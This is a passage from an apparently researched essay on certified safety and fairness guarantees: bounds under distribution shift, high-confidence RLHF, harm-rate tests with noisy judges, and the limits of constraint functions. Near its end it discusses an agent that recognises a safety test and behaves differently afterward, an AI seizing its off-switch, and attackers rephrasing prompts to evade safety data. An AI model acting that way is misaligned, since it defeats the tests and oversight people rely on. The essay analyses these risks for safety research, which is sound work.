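The positive rate in a group changes by the covariance between ω and the prediction, which can't exceed the product of their standard deviations in size. If both groups have positive rates near 50% and ω has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each, each rate can change by at most about 0.05. A gap of 0.05 between the groups could therefore grow to about 0.15 if the rates move in opposite directions.

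In a *label shift*, the share of people with a positive outcome changes within a group, but people with the same outcome keep the same distribution of features. The classifier's error rates stay the same, so equalized odds is unaffected. Each group's rate of positive predictions changes by the change in that share times the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates. For a classifier with rates of 80% and 20%, changes of 5 percentage points in opposite directions in two groups can add 0.06 to the gap between their positive prediction rates. The effect is larger for an accurate classifier than for a poor one, and is zero for random guessing.

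Chen and colleagues tested the bounds on US census surveys of 1.6 million people, using classifiers that predict income. For models trained on a state's 2014 data and used there in 2018, the label-shift bound was higher than the actual change in the gap but of the same order of magnitude. For models moved from one state to another, the covariate-shift bound on this gap was useful only for some decision thresholds.

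These bounds depend on the true violation before the shift, which is unknown. A user can still combine them with a safety test by tightening the test's limit. If the gap after the shift may be at most 0.15 and the shift could add up to 0.10, the test should require a gap of at most 0.05. The guarantee then holds after any shift of the assumed kind and size, but meeting the stricter limit takes more data.

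### Covering every mix of groups at once

Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, return to changing group proportions and aim for a guarantee that holds across a whole range of them. They define a model as fair if its overall behavior stays the same as the mix of groups changes. If a model gives positive predictions to 80% of one group and 40% of the other, its overall positive rate falls linearly from 80% to 40% as the second group's share grows from 0 to 1. The total drop equals the demographic-parity gap. This gap is the same for every mix, so an ordinary constraint on it still holds when the mix changes, even though the overall rate can change.

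Their method, STABLE, trains 30 models, each on data reweighted to a different mix of groups. It then combines them so that the overall rate stays close to a target chosen by the user. The user also sets a limit c on the average squared distance from the target. With high probability, the distance at *every* mix in the range is at most

(√c + estimation error) × (1 + distance of the mix from the average mix / standard deviation of the mixes)

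If the mixes are spread evenly over the range, the second factor is about 2.7 at either end. With c at 0.01, the rate could therefore miss the target by 27 percentage points plus the estimation error. The guarantee is loose, and like Fairlearn's, it adds slack to the user's limit.

STABLE did much better in practice. On the census data and on COMPAS, a data set about criminal reoffending, it kept the overall rate closer to the target than any other method did. It sometimes lost more accuracy, most clearly under demographic parity on the census data. Taturyan and colleagues also trained models in California and tested them in 11 other states. STABLE again stayed closest to the target, but its rate still varied with the states' racial mix, which they attribute to differences between states other than group proportions.

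### What the user must know in advance

According to Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*, most real shifts combine several kinds of change. Chen and colleagues can't simply add their two bounds to handle a combined shift, because the second bound depends on the population after the first change.

Three kinds of change are largely outside all these guarantees. The first is a change in behavior within groups, which Shifty and STABLE assume does not happen. In a recession, for example, borrowers in every group may default more often. Chen and colleagues allow for such a change only if the user can specify its kind and bound its size.

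People may also respond to the model. Loan applicants who learn which features a bank's classifier rewards may change them or stop applying. Chen and colleagues derive a bound for this, but only in a simple setting where everyone has the same kind of threshold to cross and limited means to cross it. SPIN excludes changes that the policy causes.

The third is unforeseen novelty. If a group is absent from the old data, Shifty has no records to reweight for that group. The same is true of a new drug, or of prompts unlike any in a language model's safety data.

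(Corrupted data void the guarantee as well, since a bound computed from false records need not hold for the real population.)

Requiring the user to describe the shift makes the assumption about it explicit. An ordinary Seldonian algorithm assumes that nothing will change, which a user may never notice. A university may have a good forecast of next year's applicants, and Shifty can turn that forecast into a guarantee. But the description can be wrong, and δ doesn't include the chance of this. If a user is 90% sure of the ranges and sets δ to 5%, the chance of getting an unacceptable model could be as high as 15%.

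A user can widen the ranges to be safer, but the algorithm will then return NSF more often. Choosing good ranges is difficult even in a simulation. In both of Giguere and colleagues' data sets, the shift in the first experiment falls just outside the ranges they chose for the second, so a user who had supplied those ranges would have had no guarantee against a shift the researchers considered worth testing. Thomas and colleagues' objection to making users responsible for an assumption is weaker here, though, because a hospital or university may know more about its future population than the algorithm's designer.

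Group proportions are also easy to monitor. A bank can count the applicants from each group every month and withdraw the model if the proportions leave the stated ranges. Detecting a change in behavior within groups usually requires new outcome data, which arrive only after the model has made its decisions. For a constraint on delayed impact, that may be years later.

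## Can the method certify a language model?

A safety test needs only one score per record, so it can test a language model the same way it tests a classifier. The language model answers each prompt in the safety data, a second model scores the answers for harm, and the test bounds the average score. The certificate's usefulness depends mostly on how well the second model scores harm and on the choice of prompts.

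### Separating harm from helpfulness

A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then usually fine-tune it on example answers and on human preferences. The second kind of fine-tuning is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score r. The usual assumption is that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability

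1 / (1 + e^−(r(y₁) − r(y₂)))

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as.

A single score mixes helpfulness with harm, and the most complete answer to a request for help with a crime may also be the most harmful. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore asked people to rank each pair of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and to label each answer as safe or harmful. The helpfulness rankings train a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels train a *cost model*, which should give harmful answers a cost above 0 and safe ones a cost below 0. The language model is then trained with a Lagrange multiplier to maximize the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit.

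Dai and colleagues first required *every* answer to have a cost of at most 0. They replaced this with a limit on the average cost because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that every possible answer is safe. After three rounds of training, the share of answers that people labeled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on their test prompts. But their method, Safe RLHF, has no safety test, so it doesn't bound the probability that the true average cost exceeds the limit.

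### Adding a safety test

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* adds one. Its algorithm, HC-RLHF, uses the constraint function

g(θ) = (expected cost of the model's answers) − τ

Candidate selection maximizes reward under a deliberately pessimistic version of the constraint:

average cost + K(δ) × (standard deviation of the costs) ≤ τ

K(δ) = 4t/√B + 2t/√n

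Here B is the number of answers in one training step, n is the number of safety prompts, and t comes from Student's t-distribution and differs slightly between the two terms. The first term allows for the noise in estimates from small batches, and the second is the doubled margin from the UMass tutorial. The researchers chose the multipliers 4 and 2 by experiment.

Training used four processors with 32 answers each. If that means B is 128, and if n is 4,000 and δ is 10%, then K is about 0.5, so the training constraint requires the average cost to be half a standard deviation below the limit. The safety test requires a margin of only 0.02 standard deviations, so a candidate that meets the training constraint should pass it easily.

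As in Safe RLHF, a Lagrange multiplier enforces the constraint during training. Training penalizes each answer for its cost and for the squared distance between that cost and the average. The second penalty also applies to unusually safe answers, though their low cost normally outweighs it.

The safety test computes a Student's t upper bound from the costs of the candidate's answers to the held-out prompts. (The printed algorithm compares the bound with 0 instead of τ, which is correct only if τ is 0.)

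### What the experiments show

The researchers applied HC-RLHF to three small models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B, which have between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters.

To check the guarantee, the researchers ran the 30 trials mentioned earlier, in which every candidate passed the safety test. They used the smallest model, with τ at 0, and every returned model was safe on a large held-out data set. As with the NSF rate, thirty independent trials with no failures could only show that the failure rate was below 9.5%, just under the permitted 10%. These trials were not fully independent, because their training sets were bootstrap resamples of the same data.

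The trials also provide little evidence about whether the safety test works. Every candidate was safe, so the algorithm would have had the same perfect record without a test. A more informative experiment would include candidates slightly over the limit and count how many pass.

A second experiment used Llama 3.2-3B with 72,000 training prompts, 4,000 safety prompts and five values of the limit τ. Safe RLHF met the limits of 0, −4 and −7 but not −9 or −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. One trial per limit is too few to establish a failure rate for either method, but the results are consistent with the fact that Safe RLHF, unlike HC-RLHF, trains without a margin below the limit.

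The researchers also had GPT-4o mini compare the two methods' Llama models on 100 new prompts:

| Criterion | HC-RLHF won | Tie | Safe RLHF won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |

Excluding ties, chance would produce a helpfulness gap this large about 1% of the time and a harmlessness gap this large about 6% of the time, so the evidence that HC-RLHF's answers are less harmful is fairly weak. The reward model used in training rated HC-RLHF more favorably than the outside judge, GPT-4o mini, did. For Qwen2.5-3B, the reward model scored HC-RLHF's answer higher in 92% of cases where both answers counted as safe, while GPT-4o mini rated HC-RLHF more helpful on 57% of the prompts it judged.

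### What the certificate covers

HC-RLHF has at most a δ probability of returning a model whose average score from one particular cost model exceeds τ. This guarantee holds for prompts drawn from the same population as the safety prompts, and only if the sample average is normally distributed. With 4,000 prompts, normality is a reasonable approximation unless a few rare answers have extremely high scores, in which case Student's t fails.

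The cost model is an imperfect substitute for human judgment. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, cost models ranked pairs of answers the same way as people 70% to 76% of the time, and people agreed with one another on 67% of safety judgments. HC-RLHF uses the same cost model for training and for the safety test, so the test can't detect kinds of harm that the cost model misses.

It is also unclear what a cost of 0 means in HC-RLHF. The cost model learns only from differences in cost between two answers to the same prompt, and adding 5 to every cost leaves those differences unchanged. Safe RLHF fixes the zero point by also training on the labels "safe" and "harmful." HC-RLHF leaves out this step, but its developers still count answers with a cost above 0 as harmful. A user who wants τ to correspond to a tolerable amount of harm would first have to compare the costs with human labels.

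The researchers acknowledge that the guarantee assumes the mix of prompts stays the same, and that users may rephrase harmful requests to evade detection. Reweighting for a new mix of groups, as in the previous section, helps little here because attackers look for prompts that are absent from the safety data.

### When a good average hides terrible answers

Suppose a model answers 1,000 safety prompts and each answer gets a harm score. The 990 harmless answers score −5 each and the 10 extremely harmful ones score 100 each, so the average is −3.95. With δ at 10%, the Student's t margin is 0.42, so the upper bound is about −3.5 and the model easily passes a limit of 0. A model that gave only very mildly harmful answers, each scoring 0.1, would fail.

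HC-RLHF's training constraint would steer training away from the first model, because the model's costs have a standard deviation of about 10.4 and half of that is enough to exceed the limit. But the guarantee depends on the safety test, which the model passes.

A constraint on the rate of harmful answers, with each answer labeled harmful or not, addresses this. If 10 of 1,000 answers are harmful, the exact 95% upper bound on the rate is again 1.7%, so the model fails any limit below that. The rate also has a clear meaning, unlike an average cost. But the constraint counts a rude answer and a recipe for a nerve agent equally, unless the user sets a separate, stricter limit for the gravest harms.

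Another option is to limit the average cost of the worst answers, such as the worst 1%. This measure, *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), is 100 in the example. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a training method called RAD, which compares the whole distribution of a model's costs with that of the starting model. The user can give more weight to the answers with the highest costs, and the CVaR version counts only those.

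In tests on Qwen2.5-3B, the cost model rated 97% of the CVaR version's answers as safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% for the starting model. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a much lower cost among its worst answers, so a constraint on average cost would have favored Safe RLHF, the wrong model for a user who mainly wants to avoid very harmful answers. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts, GPT-4o mini chose the CVaR version in 29% of comparisons and Safe RLHF in 25%, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

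RAD's constraint adds up the improvements across the cost distribution and ignores the parts where the new model is worse. Chittepu and colleagues therefore prove a reduction in CVaR only if no such parts remain, which they say typically happens as training converges. A certificate would need a bound on the tail computed from a large held-out dataset. At δ = 5%, for example, the confidence band behind Anderson's bound gives no information about the worst 1% of answers until there are about 15,000 records.

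### Certifying a rate of harm

Human labels are expensive, so developers often have another language model judge the answers. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct for the judge's mistakes using a small set of answers that people have labeled too. If the judge flags a share T of harmful answers and a share F of harmless ones, a limit of τ on the true harm rate becomes a limit on the rate of flags:

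F + (T − F) × τ

Suppose at most 5% of a model's answers may be harmful, and the judge flags 80% of harmful answers and 10% of harmless ones. The limit on flagged answers is then 13.5%. The test subtracts a margin from this limit to allow for chance, including uncertainty about the judge's two flag rates.

Correcting for the judge's errors can make the test stricter than using the human labels alone, despite the extra data. Suppose people have labeled 1,000 answers, 30 of them as harmful, and the judge has labeled 10,000 more. At a 5% error level, the model passes only if the judge flags at most 11.8% of the answers, which corresponds to a true harm rate of 2.5%. With only the human labels and the exact binomial bound, a model could pass with up to 38 harmful answers in 1,000, or 3.8%. A better judge, which flags 90% of harmful answers and 1% of harmless ones, raises the highest harm rate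 that passes to about 4.1%. False alarms matter so much because, when harm is rare, even a modest rate of them can outnumber the correct flags.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on toxicity data sets and on answers from the model that Safe RLHF started with, and the error rates stayed near the permitted 5%. Their theorem adds an error term that shrinks only as the data grow, so the test is approximate in Seldonian terms, although they describe the guarantee as holding for finite samples. They warn that the test may be inaccurate for rare failures and that people often disagree about which answers are harmful.

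Even with perfect labels, detecting rare harms takes many prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) analyzes results from AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. If a model gives no harmful answer to any of them, the 95% upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57%. Kaur also calculates that, for any harm rate below about 1 in 70,000, a clean result on 100,000 prompts would reduce the odds of that rate, compared with a rate half as large, by less than half. For such rare harms, developers would need a more sensitive test or other kinds of evidence.

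It is easier to certify that a model is *unsafe* than that it is safe. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search for harmful answers to a single prompt and add up their probabilities. The sum is a proven minimum for the probability of harm, even when ordinary sampling finds no harm. *BEAVER* (2025) gives a similar result for a population of prompts. From 300 adversarial prompts on privacy, it shows with 95% confidence that at least 42% of such prompts are risky for each of five models. A low minimum would not show that a model is safe, because the true risk could be higher.

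### Conversations and agents

A guarantee for a single answer weakens over a conversation. If a model is safe with probability at least 99% at each turn, whatever happened before, the guaranteed probability that all 100 turns of a conversation are safe is only 37%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) groups similar points in a conversation and reports a lower bound about twice as high as multiplying the per-turn probabilities gives.

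Certification is harder for *agents*, language models that carry out tasks with software tools. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) points out that each of an agent's steps depends on earlier ones, whereas standard bounds assume independent records. A developer can avoid this problem by counting a whole task as one record, as in off-policy evaluation. About 3,000 independent tasks without harm would then certify a harm rate of at most 0.1% per task, regardless of how the steps within a task depend on one another.

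Testing an agent on a whole task may be impractical when the task is long and dangerous, such as acquiring its own computing resources. Evaluators can instead start the agent at several milestones and see whether it reaches the next one. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate what such tests prove. In their example, the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones, and the evaluator wants 97.5% confidence that the agent's chance of completing the task is at most 1%.

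Counting each try at a milestone as one attempt, the record covers at least 169 further attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. Ten failures are still consistent with a success rate of nearly 9% at each milestone, and an agent that can retry each milestone separately will eventually complete them all. The calculation also assumes that the agent never does better in deployment than in the tests, even after learning from its failures, and the tests can't check this.

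A certificate for a model's behavior usually becomes invalid when the developer updates the model. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) instead certify a filter around the agent. Engineers describe each situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent can write to protected files. The method uses past logs to compute a confidence set for the probabilities that each action leads from one situation to another. It then finds the most harmful sequence of permitted actions and blocks actions until the risk of irreversible harm is within the user's limit. Halting is always permitted and counts as safe, much like returning No Solution Found (NSF) in a Seldonian algorithm.

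The bound holds for any model that obeys the filter because the confidence set describes the environment, not the agent. For the same reason, the set covers every possible filter at once, so the same logs can be used to choose the filter and to certify it. In tests with seven controllers, six of them built on language models, no unsafe outcome occurred in 1,050 episodes.

The drawback is a loose bound on each action. With 100 combinations of situation and action, two possible outcomes each and δ at 5%, the confidence set still allows a harm rate of up to 6.4% for an action that caused no harm in 1,000 logged uses. The filter can treat the action as harmless only if the engineers state beforehand that it cannot lead directly to harm. If they are wrong, or if their yes-or-no facts leave out something that affects the outcome, the certificate can fail.

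## Does certification move the problem into writing the constraint?

Thomas and colleagues say at the start of their 2019 paper that their framework does not give machines morality or human-like values, and that it does not address undesirable behavior the user never considered. The narrower problem they address is that users often know what they want to avoid but have no effective way to make an algorithm avoid it. The framework moves the work of preventing that behavior from the user to the algorithm's designer.

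The user still has to supply g. According to Stanford News, the work rests on the premise that *if* people can define unsafe or unfair outcomes mathematically, algorithms can learn to avoid them with high confidence. Several authors doubt that "if". Most of them write about specifications in general rather than Seldonian algorithms, but their doubts combine into an argument:

1. The guarantee covers only g.
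2. The user must be able to estimate g from the available data.
3. The harms that matter most are unforeseen or hard to measure.
4. Certification therefore leaves the hardest part of safety undone.

### A constraint that misses a dangerous night

It is true by definition that the guarantee covers only g. The harm score from the diabetes experiment shows how much a sensible g can miss. Every minute with blood sugar below 108 mg/dL scores

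(108 − blood sugar)² / 1623

and all other minutes score zero. The day's score is the average over its minutes, and the constraint requires that the expected score not rise. Consider an invented patient and two policies:

| | Current policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Blood sugar during a three-hour dip every day | 80 mg/dL | 90 mg/dL |
| Nights that also include two hours at 40 mg/dL | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
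| Expected harm score | 0.061 | 0.027 |

The new policy cuts the expected score by more than half, so it satisfies the constraint. But the patient can now expect nearly four dangerous nights a year instead of about one every three years. The squared term gives deep dips extra weight, and a dangerous night adds 0.24 to the day's score, four times as much as the old daily dip. Even so, these few nights add too little to outweigh an improvement that happens every day. More data would only make the algorithm more certain that the average has fallen.

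The score also treats every day separately. Thomas and colleagues note that repeated moderate hypoglycemia can make it harder for a person to detect later episodes. Ten bad nights in a row are therefore probably worse than ten spread over a year, although the average score is the same. A user could score whole months instead of days, but a year of records would then contain only 12 scores.

### What each repair costs

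Once somebody has noticed the problem, the user can rewrite the constraint. The table compares five attempts. A night is dangerous if blood sugar falls below 50 mg/dL. The last column shows how many nights of records a policy needs for at least an even chance of passing if it causes dangerous nights at the current rate of 1 in 1,000. This assumes that δ is 5%, nights are independent, and the records come from the policy under test.

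| Constraint | Rules out the new policy above? | Nights needed |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous nights are at most 0.3% of all nights | Yes | 1,600 |
| Dangerous nights are no more common than now | Yes | 9,000 under each policy, even if the new one causes none |
| Average score does not rise, with 10 points for a dangerous night | Yes | 660, if the current average is known |
| Average score of the worst 1% of nights does not rise | Yes | Over 15,000 |
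| Blood sugar falls below 70 mg/dL on at most 10% of nights | No | 29 |

The fixed limit of 0.3% requires more than four years of records, and it would still let dangerous nights become three times as common as they are now. Forbidding any increase requires about 25 years of records on each policy. The figure for the worst 1% of nights again comes from the confidence band that Anderson's bound is based on.

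Giving a dangerous night 10 points is the easiest fix, but it lets the algorithm trade one harm for another. A policy that eliminated the daily dip could cause dangerous nights seven times as often as now and still satisfy the constraint.

The limit on nights below 70 mg/dL needs only a month of records, but it doesn't solve the problem here. Under the new policy, glucose falls below 70 on just 1% of nights, so the policy passes easily. A warning sign is a useful substitute for the real harm only if it becomes more common when the harm does.

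These numbers are too low when the records come from the old policy, as they usually do. In the diabetes experiment, only about a quarter of the recorded days fit any one candidate, which would raise the requirement from 1,600 nights to 6,400. Student's t would require fewer nights, but it is unreliable for harms this rare.

A clinic could collect 1,600 independent nights in a single day by taking one from each of 1,600 patients, but the guarantee would then cover the average patient. An average of 0.3% dangerous nights could mean that 3% of patients have one every ten days. Pooling therefore gives up the guarantee for the individual patient, which Thomas and colleagues count as a strength of their experiment.

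A doctor who knows which evening doses cause the dangerous nights can prohibit those doses. This requires no data, but users of a learning algorithm often lack this kind of knowledge.

So the user can measure this harm and write a constraint on it, but one patient can hardly supply enough data to enforce it.

### When the measure is not the harm

A dangerous night is easy to recognize in a glucose record, but other harms never appear directly in the data. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) distinguish a *construct*, such as a patient's need for care, from its *operationalization*, the formula that stands in for it. They argue that many of the harms in the literature on algorithmic fairness come from a mismatch between the two.

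Their clearest example comes from a study by Obermeyer and colleagues of US programs that give extra help to patients with complex health problems. Many models that choose patients for these programs use the cost of a patient's care to measure need. Because Black patients had less access to care, their past costs were much lower than those of white patients with comparable needs. Under one model, only 18% of the patients identified for a program were Black.

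A Seldonian algorithm could certify such a model as fair. Suppose the constraint requires the average error in predicted *costs* to be the same for Black and white patients. A model that predicted every patient's costs perfectly would satisfy it, but would still pass over Black patients whose costs were low only because they had received too little care.

Jacobs and Wallach adapt a set of tests from the social sciences for finding such mismatches. A user could apply several of them to g before certifying anything:

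- *Does the measure stay the same when the thing it measures has not changed?* The UK's Universal Credit system measured a claimant's monthly income over a one-month window. Two monthly paychecks could fall within one window, and the system then treated the claimant as earning twice as much.
- *Does it agree with other measures?* Agreement is reassuring only if the other measures don't share the same flaw. Two scores for the risk of reoffending may agree because both count arrests instead of crimes.
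- *Does it predict things that it should predict?* For the insulin score, a user could check whether patients with higher scores make more emergency visits. If most emergencies follow days with ordinary scores, the score is missing something.

Language models often supply the harm labels in safety evaluations of other language models, and the same tests apply to these judges. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses Jacobs and Wallach's framework to examine them.

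None of these tests produces a number that a user could add to δ. Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is a matter of degree and depends on critical reasoning. A certificate at 95% confidence therefore does not account for the chance that g measures the wrong thing.

### Searching against an imperfect measure

A flawed measure may do little damage when people only observe it, but much more when an algorithm searches for solutions that satisfy it. This is a version of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure tends to stop being a good one once it becomes a target. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) argues that fairness metrics are usually simplistic versions of richer ideas about equality and discrimination, so algorithms that optimize for them do not always distribute benefits and burdens equally.

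Candidate selection in a Seldonian algorithm picks the solution with the highest estimated reward among those that seem likely to pass the safety test. Reducing g further does not improve a solution's ranking. Whether optimizing the reward in this way makes an unmeasured harm worse depends on how that harm is related to the reward.

Suppose many policies have the same measured harm but differ in unmeasured harm. If reward and unmeasured harm are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, the policy with the highest reward out of 10 has, on average, 0.8 standard deviations more unmeasured harm than a typical policy, and the best of 1,000 has 1.6 more. Selecting for reward has no effect on expected unmeasured harm if the correlation is zero, and reduces it if the correlation is negative. Fresh safety data don't change these results, because the safety test also measures only g.

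In the main diabetes experiment, the patient often spent more time with high blood sugar, because the constraint covered only low blood sugar and better rewards required the increase. When the researchers started from a much worse range of doses, the same kind of constraint led to policies that reduced both low and high blood sugar.

Thomas and colleagues discuss a related problem in their regression algorithms. With plenty of data, these tend to return models whose discrimination is just under the limit, although the real goal is to discriminate as little as possible. Their remedy is to keep the constraint and add a penalty for discrimination to the objective. A badly chosen penalty weight can't make the algorithm unsafe, because the safety test still applies the limit. The penalty removes the incentive to discriminate up to the limit, but only for discrimination as the user has defined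 it.

### Harms that nobody thought of

The claim about unforeseen harms is more convincing for some systems than for others. The main harm in the running example is foreseen, since doctors have long known that too much insulin is dangerous. It is also visible in the records, but its rarity makes it hard to certify against.

Constraints are harder to write for general-purpose systems. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) identifies two limits of formal specifications. Some tasks may be too complex to specify, and the paper reports a conjecture that many would need more than a million lines of code. For other tasks, people can't agree on what the specification should be. The paper notes that the EU's AI Act is 144 pages long and still far from formal.

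A constraint function is easier to write than a full specification because it only has to describe one harm. "Dangerous nights are at most 0.3% of all nights" takes one line, whereas a full account of good diabetes care would take a textbook. This advantage shrinks as the user tries to cover more harms, since a complete list of prohibitions would be about as hard to write as a complete specification.

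*Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (2025) presents AutoSpec, a program that makes an under-specified task more precise. AutoSpec may fail to find a suitable version even if one exists, but any behavior that satisfies the version it finds also satisfies the original. This guarantee, too, covers only what the user wrote, so it gives no assurance about harms the user left out.

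*Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) sets out a more extreme version of the objection. The argument is that any attempt to specify human values will be imperfect, that an imperfect goal gives an agent reasons to disrupt the environment people need to survive, and that restrictions on a powerful enough agent will fail by default. A constraint function is one such restriction.

This argument matters little for a dose calculator with two adjustable settings, which cannot look for ways around a rule. It matters more for an agent that could recognize a safety test and behave differently afterward. The safety data would then no longer represent the agent's later behavior, and the guarantee would fail even if the constraint g were perfect.

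### What enforcement adds

Even if every premise held, it would not follow that certification achieves little, because a correctly written constraint is still difficult to enforce. In the diabetes experiment, the comparison algorithm's reward penalized low blood sugar, yet the algorithm often made low blood sugar worse when data were scarce.

Choosing a penalty is also harder than choosing a limit. In the invented hiring problem, Thomas and colleagues found that a penalty weight of about 4.9 was needed to reduce the average gap between the groups to 0.1. They could find that weight only by simulating large amounts of data that an employer would not have. The limit of 0.1 is in the same units as the aptitude scores, so an employer can decide whether it is acceptable without knowing anything about the algorithm.

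*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a similar case for constraints in general. An engineer who writes a reward function has to guess which function will lead a particular training method to a satisfactory policy, and the result is often unforeseen behavior. Stating some requirements as separate constraints leaves the reward with less to do. (The 2017 preprint of the Seldonian work also warns that a reasonable-looking objective can produce unacceptable behavior. Thomas and colleagues cite Goethe for this, presumably for "The Sorcerer's Apprentice.")

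The AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy hopes to rule out some dangers indirectly. If an AI that seized control of its own off-switch would score poorly on its objective, then a proof that the AI scores well would show that it doesn't seize the switch. The forum post *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* is skeptical of such indirect arguments and favors addressing each danger directly. A Seldonian constraint is direct in this sense because its test measures the harm itself, provided that somebody has named the harm and can measure it.

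A separate constraint is also easier to dispute and revise. A doctor who reads "the average harm score must not rise" can ask what happens on the worst nights, and can change that rule without changing the objective. If the same concern were one term in a long reward function, the doctor would also have to work out how it interacts with the other terms.

NSF is useful here too. A user who has only a year of records and demands no increase in dangerous nights will almost certainly get NSF instead of a policy. An ordinary algorithm would return a policy, and the user might never learn that the data could not support the demand.

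### Who chooses g, τ and δ?

In UMass Amherst's *New Machine Learning Algorithms Offer Safety and Fairness Guarantees*, Thomas points to a paper that lists 21 definitions of fairness, and he says that users should choose the one that suits their application. In the 2019 paper, Thomas and colleagues discuss diabetes and ask whether a slight increase in mild hypoglycemia is acceptable in return for a significant drop in high blood sugar, and how to quantify "slight," "mild" and "significant." They also leave these questions to practitioners.

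The running example suggests that practitioners may need help with this. A doctor who would recognize a dangerous night might not realize that an average can hide it, and a statistician who understands averages might not know which nights matter. In the Los Angeles Times' *Even computer algorithms can be biased* (2019), Leo Anthony Celi, an intensive-care doctor and MIT researcher, objected more broadly that machine learning experts should stay involved throughout, not only at the design stage, and that doctors, nurses and pharmacists should be more active in developing the algorithms they use. Thomas argues in the same article that experts in other fields should not need detailed knowledge of how algorithms work. The two positions are compatible if an expert helps to write g and a sound algorithm then enforces it.

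Some choices that look technical also involve values. Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers usually compare two groups' error rates by their difference or their ratio. Suppose one user limits the difference to 5 percentage points and another requires the ratio of the lower rate to the higher to be at least 0.8. Error rates of 1% and 2% satisfy only the first user, and rates of 40% and 50% satisfy only the second. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many disputes over fairness formulas are really disputes about values, and that people should have them openly. Mathematical language makes these disputes less accessible to the people the systems affect most.

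The "user" in the Seldonian framework is the person who runs the algorithm, who is often not the person at risk. If a company gives 10,000 patients personal insulin policies and sets δ to 5%, the guarantee allows an average of up to 500 patients to receive a policy that violates the constraint. The company might accept this in exchange for faster improvements, while the patients might prefer a smaller δ even if they had to wait longer. The framework doesn't require the company to ask them.

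The law also limits the user's choice of constraint. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *New approach needed to address bias in machine learning and AI systems*, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argue that common ways of measuring bias and fairness clash with the fundamental aims of EU non-discrimination law. If they are right, a model could satisfy a popular fairness constraint with high confidence and still conflict with those aims.

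A certificate can also make a poor definition of safety or fairness seem trustworthy. The UMass Amherst article has "safety and fairness guarantees" in its headline, but the guarantees cover only what the user has defined as unsafe or unfair. A patient whose new insulin policy came with a 95% safety guarantee would be unlikely to guess that the policy could make dangerous nights ten times as common. If the certificate stated g, τ and δ in plain words, the patient's doctor would at least have a chance to object.
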